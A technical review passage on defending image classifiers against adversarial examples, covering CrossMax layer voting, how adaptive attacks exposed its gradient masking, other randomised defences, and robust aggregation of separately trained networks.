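Outlier clipping hurt performance far more than the attacks it was meant to stop. In LunarLander, this may be because some genuine changes are sudden. The observation includes a number that switches from 0 to 1 when a leg touches the ground, and after a long flight at 0, a filter could treat the landing as an outlier. The exact clipping rule is also unclear, because Mohan and colleagues give the limit as four median absolute deviations, while the documentation of the *RoAd-RL* software describes it in standard deviations, which a single outlier can inflate.

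## CrossMax: a robust vote among the layers of one image classifier

An image classifier processes an image layer by layer, and a defender can read a prediction from any layer. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combine these predictions with an aggregator called CrossMax, which adjusts their logits before taking a median or similar statistic. An altered image affects every layer, so the defence depends on the layers responding differently.

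### How an attack changes each layer's prediction

Fort and Lakshminarayanan read a prediction from a layer by attaching a linear probe, a single linear layer that turns the activations into one logit per class. They train the probes for one epoch and leave the rest of the network unchanged. The network is ResNet152, a deeper version of ResNet-50. Fort (2025) reports in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the full version uses 54 layers.

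Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the final output of a network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, using 128 images and a budget of 8/255. The probes on all but the last few layers lost little accuracy, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only in those last layers. When the attack made the network classify a dog as a car, the probes on most layers still classified it as a dog.

Attacks on other layers were just as local. Attacking one probe reduced its accuracy to 0 but mainly affected nearby layers. The layers fell roughly into early, middle and late groups, and fooling one group did not generally fool the others.

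These are transfer attacks from one layer to another. They show that an attack aimed only at the last layer does not fool most of the layers. Attacking one probe at a time cannot show whether a single perturbation within the budget can fool most layers at once.

At least in vision transformers, the perturbation also affects the early layers, starting with the first, and later layers turn that change into a wrong answer. *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) neutralised the effects of an attack in selected layers. Doing this in the first layer alone restored high accuracy, while doing it only in the last layers left accuracy near zero.

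*Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?* (2025) also describes features drifting from the right class to the wrong one as they pass through the network. When a detector flags an image, the paper's defence leaves out the last few layers and takes an equal vote among the layers that were most accurate on attacked images. The choice of layers depends on the attack used to create those images, and an attack aimed at the middle layers might require different layers.

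### REGroup, an earlier vote among layers

*REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) had already defended networks with a vote among layers. It uses the last five layers of a pretrained network. Each layer casts two votes, one based on its positive activations and one on its negative activations. Each vote ranks all the classes by how closely those activations match the ones produced by correctly classified training images from that class.

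In a Borda count, each vote ranks the $M$ classes, and the class in position $r$ gets $M - r$ points. The class with the highest total wins. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, one vote can put a class at most 999 points ahead of another, however extreme the activations are.

REGroup lowered the clean accuracy of ResNet-50 from 76% to 66% and raised its accuracy under PGD with a budget of 16/255 from 0% to 22%. Tiwari and colleagues argued that it did not mask gradients, since its accuracy fell steadily as the budget grew and it also resisted gradient-free attacks. But their detailed tests, including the gradient-free ones, used images that had fooled the network's ordinary output, so they show little about how hard it would be to attack the vote.

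One test of REGroup suggests that the layers are less independent than they look, because a stronger attack on the last layer also fools earlier ones. REGroup classified 48% of images correctly after PGD with a budget of 4/255. It classified only 21% correctly when PGD had to make the ordinary output at least 90% confident in a wrong class, with no limit on the perturbation.

### The noisy multi-resolution input

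Fort and Lakshminarayanan also change the network's input. They took the idea from the human eye, which makes constant small movements and sees most of a scene at low resolution. From each 32 by 32 image they make versions at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across and scale them back up to full size. They shift each version by up to three pixels, add random noise, and slightly change the contrast and colour. The network receives the four versions as one image with 12 colour channels instead of three.

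The coarse versions suppress fine-grained perturbations. If the 4 by 4 version averages blocks of 64 pixels, random changes of eight brightness steps typically shift a block's average by only one step. An attacker can shift the average by all eight steps by changing all 64 pixels in the same direction, but that change is more visible.

The network itself learns how to combine the four versions, so this stage has no robust aggregator. Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers and fine-tuned it. A low learning rate was essential, because higher rates could give equally good clean accuracy but much less robustness.

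### The CrossMax calculation

CrossMax takes the logits of all the members and proceeds as follows.

1. From each member's logits, subtract that member's highest logit. Its favourite class now scores 0 and no class scores above 0.
2. For each class, find the highest of these scores across the members and subtract it from every member's score for that class.
3. For each class, take the median across the members. If the members are layers of one network, take the $k$-th highest score instead.
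4. Return the class with the highest result.

In this example, an attacker has given member 3 a very high logit for "dog". Each cell lists the scores for cat, dog and car.

| | Original logits | After step 1 | After step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5, 4, 0 | 0, −1, −5 | 0, −1, −2 |
| Member 2 | 1, 0, −2 | 0, −1, −3 | 0, −1, 0 |
| Member 3 | 0, 10, −1 | −10, 0, −11 | −10, 0, −8 |
| Mean | 2, 4.7, −1 | −3.3, −0.7, −6.3 | −3.3, −0.7, −3.3 |
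| Median | 1, 4, −1 | 0, −1, −5 | 0, −1, −2 |

Two of the three members rank "cat" first, yet both the mean and the median of the original logits are highest for "dog". The median fails because it compares member 2's logit for "cat" with member 1's logit for "dog", and member 1's logits are higher for every class. Subtracting each member's maximum from its logits removes that difference in level, and the median is then highest for "cat". If more than half of the members rank a class first, its median after the subtraction is 0, the highest possible score, so another class can tie with it but not beat it.

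The second subtraction only raises the scores of classes that no member ranks first, such as "car" in the table. Any class that at least one member ranks first already has a highest score of 0, so subtracting the class maximum leaves it unchanged. This effect is narrower than Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended, since they added the step so that a class would need consistent support to win, rather than one outlier.

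The use of the $k$-th highest score comes from an analogy with a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. It prevents one overconfident layer from setting a class's score, just as the auction prevents the highest bid from setting the price. The paper uses $k = 3$ in its description and $k = 2$ in an ablation. According to the notes to a reproduction on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the choice of $k$ changes the results by only 1% to 2%.

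This rule protects against fewer corrupted members than a median does. With $k = 3$, a class gets the highest possible score, 0, if at least three layers rank it first. An attacker who makes three of the 54 layers rank a wrong class first can therefore force a tie, and the published algorithm has no rule for breaking one. Against a median, the attacker would have to corrupt about half of the layers. CrossMax presumably uses this rule anyway because early layers are much less accurate than late ones, so a median would depend heavily on poor predictions.

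As the attacker raises the score of a wrong class, the member that sets that score may change. Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare this to a game of cat and mouse, which should force the attacker to fool several layers consistently. But the switching also makes the gradient jump, as it does for a plain median.

### Ten models and the two subtractions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan first tested the aggregator on separate models, using ten copies of a small network, ResNet18, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. They attacked the combination with two strong variants of PGD. At the standard budget of 8/255, the plain median did no better than the mean, and both had a robust accuracy of about 0%. CrossMax still had some robust accuracy at 10/255. At 6/255, its robust accuracy was 17 times that of the mean, though a ratio like this can be large simply because the mean's accuracy is close to zero.

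They also tried every combination of the two subtractions. The next table shows the results for the ten models at a budget of 4/255, and for a single network, trained on CIFAR-100 with some adversarial training, whose layers vote.

| Subtractions | Ten models, median | Layers, second-highest | Layers, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| Member maximum | 4% | 46.9% | 48.4% |
| Class maximum | 0% | 1.6% | 0% |
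| Member maximum, then class maximum | 22% | 57.8% | 39.1% |
| Class maximum, then member maximum | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the ten models, the median alone gives 4%, and the whole gain to 22% depends on doing both subtractions in the right order. Subtracting only the class maximum discards most of the information about which class the members prefer. If all the members gave identical logits, every class would score 0.

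The gain is hard to explain as better voting. On an attacked image, subtracting the class maximum cannot raise the true class's score if even one model ranks that class first, and it may raise the scores of other classes. The step can therefore correct a wrong answer only when none of the ten models ranks the true class first. Either there were many such images, which seems unlikely, or the extra step made the attack's search less effective. Fort and Lakshminarayanan could have tested which explanation is right by taking the attacked images that the version with only the member maximum misclassified and classifying them with both subtractions.

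### Results under AutoAttack

For the main results, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the version of AutoAttack designed for randomised defences, which runs two gradient-based attacks in turn. The attack budget was 8/255, and none of the networks in the table had adversarial training.

| Data and members | Clean accuracy | Headline robust accuracy | Accuracy after both attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network, final output | 89.2% | 41.4% | 21.9% |
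| CIFAR-10, layers of one network | 87.1% | 53.1% | 43.8% |
| CIFAR-10, three networks | 91.1% | 68.0% | 59.4% |
| CIFAR-10, three networks with layer votes | 90.2% | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-100, one network, final output | 65.7% | 25.0% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-100, layers of one network | 65.7% | 46.3% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100, three networks | 66.6% | 47.7% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100, three networks with layer votes | 67.7% | 48.2% | 37.3% |

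The headline figures of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 compare well with the 73.7% and 42.7% of the best adversarially trained models of the time, which need far more computation to train.

The last column is less favourable. The headline figure appears to be the accuracy when the network reclassifies the finished attacked images with fresh noise. The lower figure probably counts an image as lost once either attack has fooled the network. By that count, accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 37.3%, which puts the defence behind the best adversarially trained model instead of ahead of it. The samples were also small. Most CIFAR-10 results come from 128 images, so the 71.9% has a standard error of about four points.

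The robust accuracy at 8/255 depends on the multi-resolution input as well as the layer vote. On ordinary pretrained networks, CrossMax over the layers kept some robust accuracy only up to a budget of about 5/255, compared with about 3/255 for the mean of the layers. With the multi-resolution input, the layer vote clearly improves a single network. It adds much less to a combination of three networks, and almost nothing on CIFAR-100. The three-network comparison is imperfect because the plain networks were successive checkpoints from one training run, while those with layer votes came from separate runs.

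Pretraining does not explain the robustness. A ResNet18 trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with its layers' votes combined, had a clean accuracy of 76.9% and a headline robust accuracy of 64.1% on 1,024 images. Brief adversarial training with a one-step attack raised the best headline figures to 78.1% on CIFAR-10 and 51.3% on CIFAR-100, with clean accuracies of 87.0% and 61.2%. After both attacks, the accuracies of these networks were 72.7% and 43.0%, about level with the best models of the time.

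### The evidence on gradient masking

Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought accidental gradient masking very unlikely, mainly because of the ablation on the layers of one network. They argued that if taking the second-highest score had been hiding the gradients, replacing it with a mean should have destroyed the robustness. Instead, robustness fell from 57.8% to 39.1%.

The measurements are too noisy to support much of this. Subtracting each member's maximum before taking a mean lowers every class's score by the same amount, so it cannot change the prediction or the gradient of the loss. The versions with and without that subtraction are therefore the same classifier, yet their measured robust accuracies are 48.4% and 40.6%. Every figure in that test is a multiple of 1/64, which suggests a sample of only 64 images.

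The ablation also keeps the second subtraction, which can mask gradients regardless of the aggregator that follows it. Suppose three members prefer "cat" to "dog" by margins of 1, 2 and 3, and a perturbation lowers all three margins equally.

| Margins lowered by | Margins | CrossMax score for cat | CrossMax score for dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1, 1.1, 2.1 | 0 | −1 |
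| 1.5 | −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 2.5 | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The answer changes once the margins have fallen by more than 2, as it would with a median of the margins. But the median of the margins would fall from the start, while the CrossMax scores stay constant until the first member switches its answer. An attacker who follows the gradient of these scores therefore sees no progress from weakening all the members together. The gradient can even point towards making "dog" *less* likely in the member closest to switching, because the score for "dog" depends on the gap between that member and the middle one. The scores have the same flat region if a mean replaces the median.

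The choice of attacks leaves a similar gap. Fort and Lakshminarayanan ran standard AutoAttack, including its gradient-free search, during development, but their headline figures come from a version that uses only gradients. They ran that version only at the end and, for fairness, did not tune the defence against it. They also kept the benchmark's default settings, so the test included no adaptive attack.

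Their other evidence is how the attacks look. Perturbations against an ordinary network look like noise, but those against the multi-resolution network changed images in ways a person can recognise. One added an edge down a pear so that it looked like two apples, and another turned a cloud into a snowy mountain. Gradient steps from a plain grey image produced recognisable pictures of the chosen class, and other networks also assigned some of these to that class.

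Recognisable pictures such as the apple show that the gradients contain information about what objects look like. However, most of these pictures came from the multi-resolution network without the layer vote, and the pear and the cloud had a budget of 128/255, 16 times the standard one. An attacker needs gradients that lead to the nearest wrong answer within 8/255, which the pictures do not establish. *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) later concluded that the defence was not robust despite its recognisable attacks.

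## How CrossMax fared against attacks designed for it

AutoAttack runs the same attacks on every network, and CrossMax's designers did not adapt it to their defence. In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr published *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, which tested CrossMax with an attack adapted to it. The attack in the first version exceeded its perturbation budget because of a bug, and they released a corrected version in February 2025. At a budget of 8/255, the corrected attack reduced robust accuracy from 61.8% to 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.8% on CIFAR-100.

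### Signs of gradient masking

Zhang's team looked at how the loss changes as an image moves away from the original. PGD works best when the loss rises fairly steadily towards a wrong answer. CrossMax's loss surface was full of spikes, so the slope at one point was a poor guide to the loss a short step away. When they averaged the loss over many random draws of the defence's noise, shifts and colour changes, the surface became smooth.

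The random input produces spikes because the losses at neighbouring points come from different draws. The vote among the layers also adds jumps, wherever a different layer starts to set a class's score. Averaging over draws smooths these jumps too, since each draw puts them in slightly different places. The smoothing therefore shows that the gradients were unreliable, but it can't separate the effect of the random input from that of the vote.

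The second warning came from a unit test for attacks introduced in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022). The tester replaces the defence's final classification with a two-class one, built so that every test image has at least one adversarial example within the budget. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. The original attack on one earlier defence succeeded on only 4%, but it succeeded on all of them after the testers corrected how it ran the network and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75.

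On CrossMax, the attack passed in only 60% of cases, and even that score overstates how good the original evaluation was. AutoAttack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 27 points from its clean level, while the final attack lowered it by almost 78, so AutoAttack found only about a third as many adversarial examples as the final attack.

An older check is whether accuracy drops to zero when the attacker has an unlimited budget. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), which attacks networks that read marks on ballot papers, reports a ResNet-20 that failed this check, keeping 16% accuracy under an iterative attack with a budget of 255/255. Large perturbations fooled CrossMax, so it passed the check.

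### Five attacks on the same defence

The table shows the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network as Zhang's team improved the attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88.9% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with more steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy that uses the mean, transferred to CrossMax | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% |

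The largest drop, 21 points, came from changing the aggregator that the attacker differentiates. The size of each drop depends partly on the order of the steps, so averaging might have caused a drop of more than 5 points if it had come first.

The transfer attack also did much better than PGD run directly on CrossMax, which Athalye and colleagues had listed as a symptom of gradient masking.

### Why the mean is easier to attack

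When a perturbation weakens all members together, the CrossMax scores stay constant at first, but the mean margin falls from the start. If three members score "cat" above "dog" by margins of 1, 2 and 3, an attacker who targets the mean can keep lowering it until all three margins have fallen by slightly more than 2. Two of the three members then score "dog" higher, and both the mean and CrossMax give the wrong answer.

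The attacker uses the mean in place of CrossMax only to find the perturbation, then tests it on the unmodified defence, as in the adaptive attacks on graph networks. No gradient passes through CrossMax during the search, so its gradient masking doesn't affect the search.

An attack on the mean can fail to transfer to CrossMax, though. If the attacker pushes the third margin from 3 to −7 and leaves the others unchanged, the mean margin drops to −1.3, but two members still prefer "cat" and CrossMax still classifies the image correctly. A robust aggregator helps in this case. An attack on the mean transfers well only if it moves most of the members, so its success against CrossMax suggests that one perturbation can fool many layers at once.

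An earlier example is EMPIR, a defence that takes a majority vote of three networks which store their numbers at different levels of precision. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an attack on the plain average of the three networks' class probabilities. The attack worked even though the average is in theory the wrong target, since fooling two networks is enough to win the vote. With 100 steps of PGD, it reduced EMPIR's accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, whereas the original evaluation had reported 13.5% at the much larger budget of 0.1.

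A plain average is not always the best substitute. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) found that the leading attacks of the time could not reliably evaluate ensemble defences, and proposed an attack that changes how much weight each model gets.

### What averaging the gradients adds

Replacing CrossMax with the mean removes the jumps caused by the vote, but the input is still random. Expectation over transformation handles this randomness by averaging the gradient over several draws before each step.

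PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel value, so its success depends on how often that sign is right. Suppose the true gradient at every pixel value is a tenth as large as the standard deviation of the noise in a single draw. If the loss is roughly linear, a step then achieves the following share of the increase in loss that a perfect gradient would give.

| Draws averaged per step | Pixel values moved the right way | Share of the possible increase |
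|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 8% |
| 10 | 62% | 25% |
| 100 | 84% | 68% |

Even a single draw per step is somewhat useful to the attack, because over many steps the random errors in the gradient partly cancel while the small correct part adds up. Running PGD for more steps therefore has some of the effect of averaging, which may explain part of the fall from 61.8% to 54.0% before the attack used explicit averaging.

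Averaging can also help an attacker against a defence that isn't random. *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022) notes that attackers have added Gaussian noise to get past jagged gradients, taking the gradient at many points near the image and following the average. Against a median-like vote, this would blur the points where the result switches from one member's output to another's.

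These attacks take more computing time, but Athalye and colleagues do not count that as protection. They argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

The last step in the sequence, further tuning, lowered accuracy by another 16 points. Drops this large from routine adjustments are common when an attack has not converged. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes an ensemble trained to make its members disagree, with a reported accuracy of 48%. Tripling the step size lowered that to 26%, using 250 steps to 10%, and making three attempts per image to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original, reduced accuracy to zero.

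### Keller Jordan's test on ten ordinary models

Two parts of the full defence could cause masking, the random input and the vote. To isolate the vote, Keller Jordan applied CrossMax to ten ordinary models in *Evaluate-CrossMax-Ensemble*, a small public code project. The table gives the accuracy of CrossMax and of a standard ensemble, which averages the models' outputs, on the same two sets of attacked images.

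| PGD computed on | CrossMax | Standard ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CrossMax | 77.8% | 78.4% |
| The standard ensemble | 2.2% | 2.4% |

CrossMax did slightly worse than averaging on the images in the first row, though it should have done better if it were correcting the mistakes of a few badly fooled models. The perturbations PGD found were almost harmless to either ensemble. With a working attack, the accuracy of both falls to about 2%, so the robust vote adds no protection here.

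Fort and Lakshminarayanan had reported only about 17% for an ensemble of this kind. Jordan attributes the difference to their stronger attack, a variant of PGD that probably overcame part of the masking. Their figure was therefore closer to the truth than one from plain PGD would have been, but still well above the 2% that remained under the transfer attack.

### The bug in the first evaluation

The first version of the evaluation reported near-zero accuracy. Fort could not reproduce this result and found the reason in the attackers' code shortly before a conference in December 2024. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the altered image that the previous round had produced. Each round kept its changes within 8/255 of its own starting image, so the total perturbation could grow by 8/255 per round, to as much as 160/255. In Fort's run it reached 15.8/255 after two rounds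 and about 30.5/255 after four. One published attack image differed from its original by 83/255, which is plainly visible.

Zhang agreed with this diagnosis, and Tramèr publicly acknowledged the mistake two days later. An evaluator can catch such an error just by measuring the difference between the finished image and the original.

Defenders make mistakes of this kind too. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini describes a defence whose evaluation code contained a bug. Changing one line reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%.

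Fort's January 2025 reply also objected that the first evaluation had used a quick demonstration model. A stronger version with all 54 layers had a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 under Fort's own adaptive attack, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The corrected evaluation, published two weeks later, gave 13.8%. The two figures don't contradict each other, because they come from different attacks and possibly different versions of the defence. Running the corrected attack on Fort's 54-layer model would show whether the extra layers help.

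Fort also argued that some successful attacks should not count as failures of the defence. At a lecture in November 2024, he asked the audience to classify attacked pictures of a house and the sea from a short list of classes. Most people chose the same classes as the network, road for the house and mountain for the sea. If a perturbation changes what people see, the original label is no longer clearly right. But two selected images and a short list of answers cannot show how often this happens. The standard benchmark also uses the original labels to score adversarially trained networks, and the best of those had 42.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-100 when CrossMax appeared.

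### The remaining 11% to 14%

The final figures are low, but an ordinary network usually has almost no accuracy left at a budget of 8/255, so some of the remaining accuracy may be real robustness. Some may also come from images on which a better attack would succeed.

The random input is another possible explanation. Suppose every attacked image fools the network on 90% of draws. Testing each image once then gives 10% robust accuracy, although no image is reliably safe. An attacker who can submit the same image several times would almost always succeed. Under a scoring rule that required an attack to succeed on all of ten draws, about 65% of these images would count as robust.

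Any real robustness probably comes from the multi-resolution input, since CrossMax and the mean were equally weak in Jordan's test, which had no such input. Applying the tuned attack to the same multi-resolution network, with a mean over its layers instead of CrossMax, would show whether this is right. If that version also kept 11% to 14%, CrossMax would be contributing nothing.

Zhang's team allow that the multi-resolution idea may have other uses. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had attributed the network's recognisable attack images to its robustness. That explanation no longer works because the network has so little robustness, but the images may still help researchers see what a network has learned.

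### Earlier and later randomised defences

CrossMax repeats a familiar pattern. In 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses* showed that combining several weak defences gave little more protection than using each one separately, and that attacks on one often worked on others. Later randomised defences mostly failed because their designers had not averaged over the randomness, or had averaged incorrectly.

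Athalye and colleagues broke three such defences in 2018:

- The first enlarged each image by a random amount and added random padding around it. Its designers had tested an attack on a small, fixed set of random patterns and thought that covering many more was computationally impossible. The fixed set was the weakness, because the perturbations fitted only those patterns. With new draws at each step, accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even when an attack counted only if it succeeded ten times out of ten.
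- Stochastic activation pruning switches off random parts of the network. The original test had taken a single gradient step. Averaging ten gradients at each of many steps reduced accuracy to 0% at a budget of 0.031.
- Another defence cropped images or rebuilt them from randomly chosen pieces. Its designers considered it crucial that the attacker could not know the random choices. Averaged gradients, with a smooth substitute for the steps that had no derivative, reduced its accuracy to 0% too.

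The share of defence papers that included an adaptive attack then rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. But all thirteen of the defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* still proved weaker than reported. One of them mixes the input with random other images and averages the resulting logits. Its designers had tested it by computing several perturbations separately and then averaging them, but most of those perturbations had failed on their own. An effective attack has to average the gradients within each step instead. The designers' supposedly adaptive attack did little better than one that ignored the defence, which was a visible warning in this case too.

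A test from June 2026 shows the same effect with a robust aggregator. Koziak and Guo attacked their own defence, which discards the least consistent of several randomly altered copies of an image. They altered every image in a stream of paintings, with a budget of 8/255. When they computed the attack on a substitute model, accuracy was about the same under PGD (73.1%) and the stronger AutoAttack (73.3%). They then ran PGD through the defence's own random copies.

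| Gradients averaged per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (attack on a substitute model) | about 80–84% |
| 1 | about 13–18% |
| 4 | about 6–9% |
| 8 | about 6–7% |

The ranges cover three ways of combining the copies, including a plain mean, and all three produced nearly the same curve. Koziak and Guo conclude that the weakness lies in the random alterations and that the choice of weights hardly matters. They claim robustness only against attacks computed on another model. Most of the damage came from the first gradient, so attacking the right system mattered far more than averaging gradients.

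Evaluating randomised defences is still not routine. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of work on robustness testing, finds no single procedure that covers both deterministic and randomised defences, and says methods for handling gradient masking are still evolving. It also notes that gradients have been computed wrongly for defences that clean images with a diffusion model. The main public leaderboard for adversarial robustness avoids having to evaluate randomised defences by accepting only deterministic ones.

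Defences that use randomness and aggregation can still be robust, however. *Blending Adversarial Training and Representation-Conditional Purification via Aggregation Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Ballarin et al., 2025) combines an adversarially trained classifier with random purification and aggregates the results. It reports higher robust accuracy than earlier defences on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, under attacks that target the whole system and account for its randomness. This defence starts from a classifier that is already robust, whereas CrossMax's main results relied on the input and the vote for robustness.

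## Combining separately trained networks with a robust average

A program can combine the outputs of several separately trained networks that classify the same input. An attacker might control some of those outputs, for example by taking over a few of the computers that run the networks. Robust statistics suit this case because most of the outputs can remain unaffected. But an attacker who alters the input reaches every network at once, and adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so most of the outputs may be affected.

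### Corrupted outputs

*Robust Federated Inference* (Dhasade, Farhadkhani et al., 2025) studies a server that sends each query to $n$ models with different owners and receives a list of class probabilities from each. Up to $f$ of the models, where $f < n/2$, may return arbitrary probabilities. The server doesn't know which ones, and they may change between queries, so it cannot exclude a model based on its past behaviour. It can instead replace the mean of the probabilities with a median, a geometric median or a trimmed mean that drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values for each class.

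These aggregators stay close to the average of the honest models, but that doesn't guarantee the same label. Suppose five models give "cat" probabilities of 0.54, 0.53, 0.52, 0.49 and 0.47, with the rest on "dog". If an attacker replaces the 0.54 with 0, the median falls from 0.52 to 0.49 and the label changes to "dog", even though the four honest models still average just over 0.50 for "cat".

| Aggregator | "Cat" before the attack | "Cat" after the attack |
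|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.510 | 0.402 |
| Trimmed mean, one dropped at each end | 0.513 | 0.493 |
| Median | 0.520 | 0.490 |

The four honest models average 0.503, which gives "cat". The trimmed mean ends up within 0.01 of that average, yet its answer is "dog".

### A certificate based on disagreement

The label is safe if the gap between the top two classes is large enough. Let $\Delta$ be this gap in the average of all $n$ models before any corruption. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the models' probabilities for the class on which they disagree most. Dhasade and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean gives the same label as the uncorrupted average whenever

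$$\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma} > \frac{\sqrt{6fn}}{n-2f} + \sqrt{\frac{f}{n-f}}$$

Multiplied by $\sigma$, the first term on the right bounds the distance from the trimmed mean to the average of the honest models, and the second bounds the distance from the honest average to the average of all $n$ models. If the two distances add up to less than half of $\Delta$, the leading class falls and the runner-up rises by less than $\Delta/2$ each, so the leading class stays ahead.

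In the example with five models, $\sigma$ is 0.026, so the gap would have to exceed 0.12, but it is only 0.02. With 17 models of which four are corrupt, the gap must exceed $5.6\sigma$, which is a demanding condition. Suppose there are two classes, and 15 models give the right one a probability of 0.9 while two give it 0.1. The gap is 0.61, but the theorem requires it to exceed 1.44, and a gap between probabilities can't be larger than 1.

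In this case, a simple count gives a better bound than the theorem, even for the plain mean. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so one corrupted model can reduce the gap by at most 2/17, and four can reduce it by at most about 0.47. The mean is therefore safe here without trimming. For 17 models and four corruptions, the theorem gives a better bound only when $\sigma$ is below about 0.08, meaning that the models nearly agree.

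### How much the robust aggregators gain

Dhasade and colleagues tested 17 models, four of them corrupted. They divided the training data unevenly, so each model had seen a different mix of classes. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100. In two attacks, the corrupted models put all their probability on one class, either the least likely one or the most likely wrong one according to the aggregate. The third attack uses PGD to optimise the corrupted probabilities through the aggregator.

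| Aggregator | No attack | Least likely class | Strongest wrong class | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 80.0% | 66.6% | 56.0% | 39.2% |
| Median | 73.6% | 66.1% | 62.9% | 41.7% |
| Geometric median | 77.0% | 75.4% | 59.6% | 39.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 77.8% | 74.9% | 60.8% | 44.9% |
| Learned aggregator | 79.6% | 76.0% | 63.7% | 49.6% |

Against PGD, the best of the fixed aggregators beat the mean by less than 6 points. When the data were divided more unevenly, the median did slightly worse than the mean under PGD, whether there were 10, 17 or 25 models. The assumption of an honest majority held in all these tests, but the honest models' outputs differed, which let the attacker move the median among them. Uneven data probably also explain the median's lower clean accuracy, since the median can ignore the outputs of the few models that recognise a class well.

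The learned aggregator, DeepSet-TM, passes each model's probabilities through the same small network, combines the outputs, and feeds the result to a second network that chooses the class. The order of the models doesn't affect the result, so training only has to cover the possible sets of corrupt models. With up to four of 17 models corrupt, there are 3,213 such sets. Each training step samples 300 of them and uses a gradient attack to choose the corrupted probabilities. DeepSet-TM combines the first network's outputs with a mean during training and a trimmed mean afterwards.

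Trimming and adversarial training each make the learned aggregator more robust. In the test with more uneven data, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 under the worst of five attacks (PGD was left out) was 30.8% with neither protection, below the plain mean's 44.5%. Trimming alone raised it to 55.0%, adversarial training alone to 54.1%, and the two together to 56.7%.

On AG-News, a set of news articles in four topics, DeepSet-TM kept 77.5% accuracy under the strongest attack tried, compared with 55.3% for the trimmed mean. That 77.5% may be too high, because PGD failed to find the worst case. It left accuracy at 83.2%, although it could have chosen the same probabilities as the simpler attack that left 77.5%, and tripling its steps changed almost nothing. With four topics and four corrupted models, an evaluator could try all 35 ways for each corrupted model to put all its probability on one topic.

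### One altered input for every network

An attacker who alters the input has less control over each output but can influence all of them. Some defences therefore train the networks to respond differently to the same perturbation. Yu and colleagues tested their MORA attack against four such methods on CIFAR-10 images, with a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. ADP diversifies the networks' predictions for wrong classes, GAL and TRS make the networks' gradients less similar, and Dverge trains each network on adversarial examples made for the others.

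An ensemble that averages its members' outputs can be wrong even when most of them are right, as in the worked example with five margins. In an ensemble of eight networks, fooling three could be enough to make the ensemble wrong when it averaged probabilities, and fooling two could be enough when it averaged logits.

A majority vote would classify such an image correctly, but this doesn't show that voting is more robust, because the attacker chose the perturbation to defeat the mean and would choose another to defeat a vote. The next table gives robust accuracy when MORA targets each way of combining the outputs.

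| Ensemble | Mean of probabilities | Majority vote | Mean of logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP, 8 networks | 1.3% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| GAL, 8 networks | 27.4% | 20.2% | 30.7% |
| TRS, 8 networks | 15.6% | 10.7% | 18.2% |
| Dverge, 3 networks | 25.3% | 22.9% | 36.8% |
| Dverge, 8 networks | 55.6% | 46.1% | 60.5% |

Voting was less robust than averaging probabilities in 11 of the 12 ensembles tested, and less robust than averaging logits in 10. Voting discards the size of each network's margin, so an attacker only has to push half of the networks just past the decision boundary. In the ten-model CrossMax experiment, a plain median likewise had no advantage at the standard attack budget.

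Voting made the ensembles appear more robust than they were because it masked the gradients. For ADP with three networks, a standard evaluation gave 41.6% robust accuracy with voting and 3.4% with averaged logits, but both fell below 0.3% under the MORA attack.

Adding networks doesn't reliably help either. When Yu and colleagues attacked adversarially trained Dverge ensembles at a budget of 0.03, going from three networks to eight lowered robust accuracy from 42.6% to 39.4% with averaged logits and from 38.2% to 34.0% with voting. Clean accuracy rose by about 3 points in both cases.

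### CEAR: a geometric median with a certificate

Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, combine five networks and certify the result with randomized smoothing. They train each network on noisy images, drawing the noise level from between 0.5 and 1.5 times a base value to make the networks differ more. The training labels are class probabilities from a separate teacher network, softened by dividing its logits by a number between 2 and 6.

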